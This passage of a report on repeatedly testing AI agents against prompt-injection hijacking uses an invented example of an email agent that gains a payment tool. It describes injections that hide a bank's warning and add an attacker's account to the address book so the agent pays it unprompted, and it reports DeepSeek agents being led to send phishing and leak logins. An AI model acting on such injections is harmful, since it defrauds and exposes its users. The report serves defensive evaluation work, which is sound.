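- user requests that leave different amounts to the agent, from paying a stated sum to a stated account to dealing with all of today's bills
- genuine bills from both old and new suppliers, to measure utility

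The new tests also have to combine payments with what the agent could already do. Li and colleagues at Perplexity warn that every added tool or connection increases the number of possible chains of actions. For instance, an attacker could already use the agent's email access to hide the bank's warning, but hiding it matters more once the agent can make payments.

The developer sets the release limits before seeing any results. All the figures here are invented, and the safeguards are on.

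| Measure | Old agent | New agent | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks that made the agent forward the inbox | 2 of 3,000 | 3 of 3,000 | At most 6 |
| New attacks that caused a payment to a stranger without approval | No payment tool | 1 of 3,000 | 0 |
| False bills that test users approved | No payment tool | 2 of 60 | At most 3 |
| Ordinary email tasks completed | 182 of 200 | 180 of 200 | At least 176 |
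| Genuine bills paid correctly | No payment tool | 187 of 200 | At least 180 |

The single payment to a stranger stops the release. An average over both injection tasks would have hidden it, because four successes in 6,000 attempts is the same rate as the old agent's two in 3,000. The limit is zero because the software is supposed to prevent this payment whatever the model does, so one success shows a mistake in the software or its rules.

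Suppose the testers find that the injection made the agent add the attacker's account to the address book. The software then treated the account as familiar and paid it without asking for confirmation. The agent had always been able to edit the address book, but that became dangerous only when the payment tool started to rely on the address book. Testing the payment tool alone would have missed the problem.

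The developer changes the software so that only the user can add account numbers. The testers then repeat the payment tests, write new attacks on the changed rule and add the successful attack to the regression test. They also need to rerun the tests without the safeguards to find out how much the agent depends on them.

If another 3,000 attempts all failed, the 0.1% bound would apply only to attacks like those. The better reason for confidence would be that the agent can no longer add accounts, but that rule can't stop users from approving false bills. Although two approvals in 60 is within the developer's limit, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, so this part of the test needs more people.

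### What official guidance says

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order had directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The centre had already changed its name once, in 2025, from the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

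CAISI's clearest advice on repeated testing is still the call in its first post on hijacking to keep evaluating defences against new attacks. In its later post on Gray Swan's competition, it described security evaluations as "a continuously moving target". CAISI doesn't say in either post how often developers should test or what result they should require.

In January 2026, the centre requested information on how to test, monitor and constrain agents. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the request also mentioned patching and ways to undo an agent's actions. It covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and responses were due by 9 March. Hayum and colleagues replied that standards should encourage developers to test against adaptive attackers as well as static benchmarks. Li and colleagues identified adaptive security benchmarks as a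 gap in research and standards. These recommendations to the centre are not its policy.

In February, the centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative's subjects include testing, evaluation and assurance, but Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative as under deliberation.

The most detailed new guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It advises organisations to test their controls with people and AI systems before deploying them, and to work with outside evaluators. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should also confirm that monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown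 mechanisms work before they restart agents after an incident.

However, this guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns agents that misbehave without an attacker during training and evaluation. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. They add in a footnote that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so a hijacking isn't a control incident in itself. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. Separating the two problems is reasonable because they have different causes, but a company that follows only this guidance could leave hijacking out of its tests.

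Other NIST work may fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and may devote one part to cybersecurity incidents involving AI. NIST's October principles for agents' identities and permissions name prompt injection as a threat. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they call for minimal, temporary access and state that "guardrails alone are insufficient". However, they cover what an agent may do rather than when to test it again.

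### Who should do the testing

| Tester | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals, filter scores and unreleased versions | Low, because it sells the product | Low per test, once it has automated the work |
| Deployer | Its own tools, permissions and data, but rarely the model's internals | Independent of the model's developer, but wants its own product to pass | Each deployer has to pay for its own tests |
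| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer or deployer allows | Higher, but may depend on the developer for access and income | High, because it needs specialists |
| Government institute | Can include unreleased models and confidential attacks | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure | Public money, which limits how much it can test |

Even careful developers can miss attacks on their own defences. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had already been through adaptive tests. A new attacker may notice an assumption that the designers took for granted.

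Outside testing has problems too. NPR reports that evaluators have less power than the AI companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the specific settings tested. Deployers therefore have good reason to test their own products, because an outside evaluator may never see their combination of tools and permissions.

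A government institute can compare unreleased models from companies that wouldn't let one another test them. It can also examine foreign models. The US institute, CAISI, found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, and got the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails, run malware and leak login details.

But CAISI's position has weakened since then. ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials. The administration has also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Customers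 can't use unpublished results to choose an agent, although developers can still use them to fix one.

It makes sense to divide the testing. Developers can run regression tests after every change, and deployers can test the tools and permissions they add. Outside evaluators are most useful for writing new attacks before a major release, while the developer still has time to act on the results.

### The cost of repeated tests

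The full procedure is too expensive to run after every small change. Suppose a developer tests ten injection tasks 3,000 times each, with safeguards on and off. That takes 60,000 runs, which would cost £6,000 at an invented price of 10p per run. Lowering the bound from 0.1% to 0.01% would cost ten times as much.

Skilled people may cost more than computing. CAISI's staff spent several days just improving AgentDojo, not including the work of developing new attacks. *AutoDojo* argues that Nasr and colleagues' attacks are hard to reproduce or scale up because they often needed human help. Its own attacker is cheap enough to run regularly, but may miss attacks that an expert would find.

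A developer can save money by matching the test to the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt might need only a small automated regression test, while adding a payment tool justifies hiring people to attack the agent. Removing unnecessary permissions also saves money, because the developer no longer has to test them. Cost is a good reason to test fewer tasks or to test less often, but not to use only old attacks.

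### Whether to publish the attacks

Publishing successful attacks lets other researchers check the results and test their own agents, but it also gives criminals injections that work. In ordinary security research, people often wait for a fix before publishing. This is less reassuring for agents, because a developer can't easily confirm that retraining has removed a weakness. Attacks that beat robust models also often work on weaker ones from other companies, so one developer's fix may leave many other agents exposed.

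Published attacks also become less useful as tests if developers train on them. Discussing a chemistry test in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models overfit to widely distributed tests. But if testers kept every attack secret, outsiders would have to trust their account of what they had tried.

One compromise is to publish the results and a general description of the attacks, but share the exact attack texts only with affected developers and trusted evaluators. Gray Swan did something similar after its competition, and CAISI arranged to receive data on participants' attack strategies. The public version should include what the attacker knew, the number of attempts, the versions tested and the success rate for each injection task. Readers could then judge a claim without being given an injection to copy.

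An independent body could also keep the attacks and run them on any agent that a company submits. NIST already tests models this way in other fields. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see or use for training. It started with quantum science, genomics and public safety. In a hijacking version, developers would need enough detail about each failure to fix it, but each detail would make the attack less useful as a hidden test. The body would therefore have to retire attacks as it disclosed them, and it would need a steady supply of new ones.
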